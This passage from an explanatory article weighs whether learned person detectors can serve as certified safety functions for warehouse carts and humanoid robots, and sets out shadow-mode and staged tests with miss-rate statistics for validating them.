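Supporters of learned detectors can reply that simpler devices often can't do the job. A scanner near the floor won't detect a hand reaching across a table, and it can't distinguish a person from a pillar in a humanoid's path. For Digit 5, the realistic alternative to a learned detector may be a barrier, and workers sometimes have to go behind barriers to clear jams.

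As a compromise, *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) proposes combining several cheap sensors of different types and assessing them together, instead of buying an expensive certified version of each. Sharif, who founded the robot-safety company 3Laws, also wants a "deterministic safety kernel" underneath the AI. This part would behave predictably even when the AI misinterprets the scene. Like a safety filter, which it closely resembles, it can't protect someone whom all the sensors have missed.

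His proposal therefore depends on whether different sensors miss different people. This is plausible for a camera paired with a radar, but much less plausible for three cameras in a dark aisle.

The case for keeping learned components out of the safety function is stronger for carts and fixed arms, because a scanner and a speed limit already provide most of the protection people need. A humanoid working without a barrier probably needs learned detection. The announcements by Mantis, Nvidia and Agility don't yet show that an outside body has certified a learned detector for that use.

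### Test data that would settle it

Makers could start by running a learned detector on carts that already have a certified scanner, without giving the detector any control. Each time the scanner stopped a cart for a person the detector had missed, they would learn about a failure without putting anyone at risk. If 100 carts each had 1,000 encounters a day, three days without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate was below one in 100,000. Showing that it was below one in 42 million, the rate that matches PL d, would take almost three and a half years without a miss.

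The carts' own records can't reveal people whom both the scanner and the detector missed. Researchers would need a third source, such as radio tags on workers' clothing or people who check a sample of the video. The data that European law requires makers to keep for a year has the same limitation, because a detector that misses someone records an empty aisle. The law also requires that data only so that makers can prove to the authorities that they comply.

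Ordinary traffic also contains too few of the hardest cases. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a crouching worker, three days of data from the 100 carts would include only about 30 such encounters. Even if the detector found the worker in all 30, it might miss up to 10% of crouching workers. Testers should stage these cases with dummies, varying posture, clothing, lighting and how much of the body is visible, and publish the worst result along with the average.

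When a learned person detector is tested, a late detection should count as a miss. If the required separation distance is 1.3 metres and the detector first registers somebody at 1 metre, the robot may not stop in time. The number of false alarms should also be published, since nuisance stops encourage people to bypass the detector.

The company would have to repeat the staged tests after every update, because retraining the network to recognise new uniforms may make it worse at recognising people who crouch.
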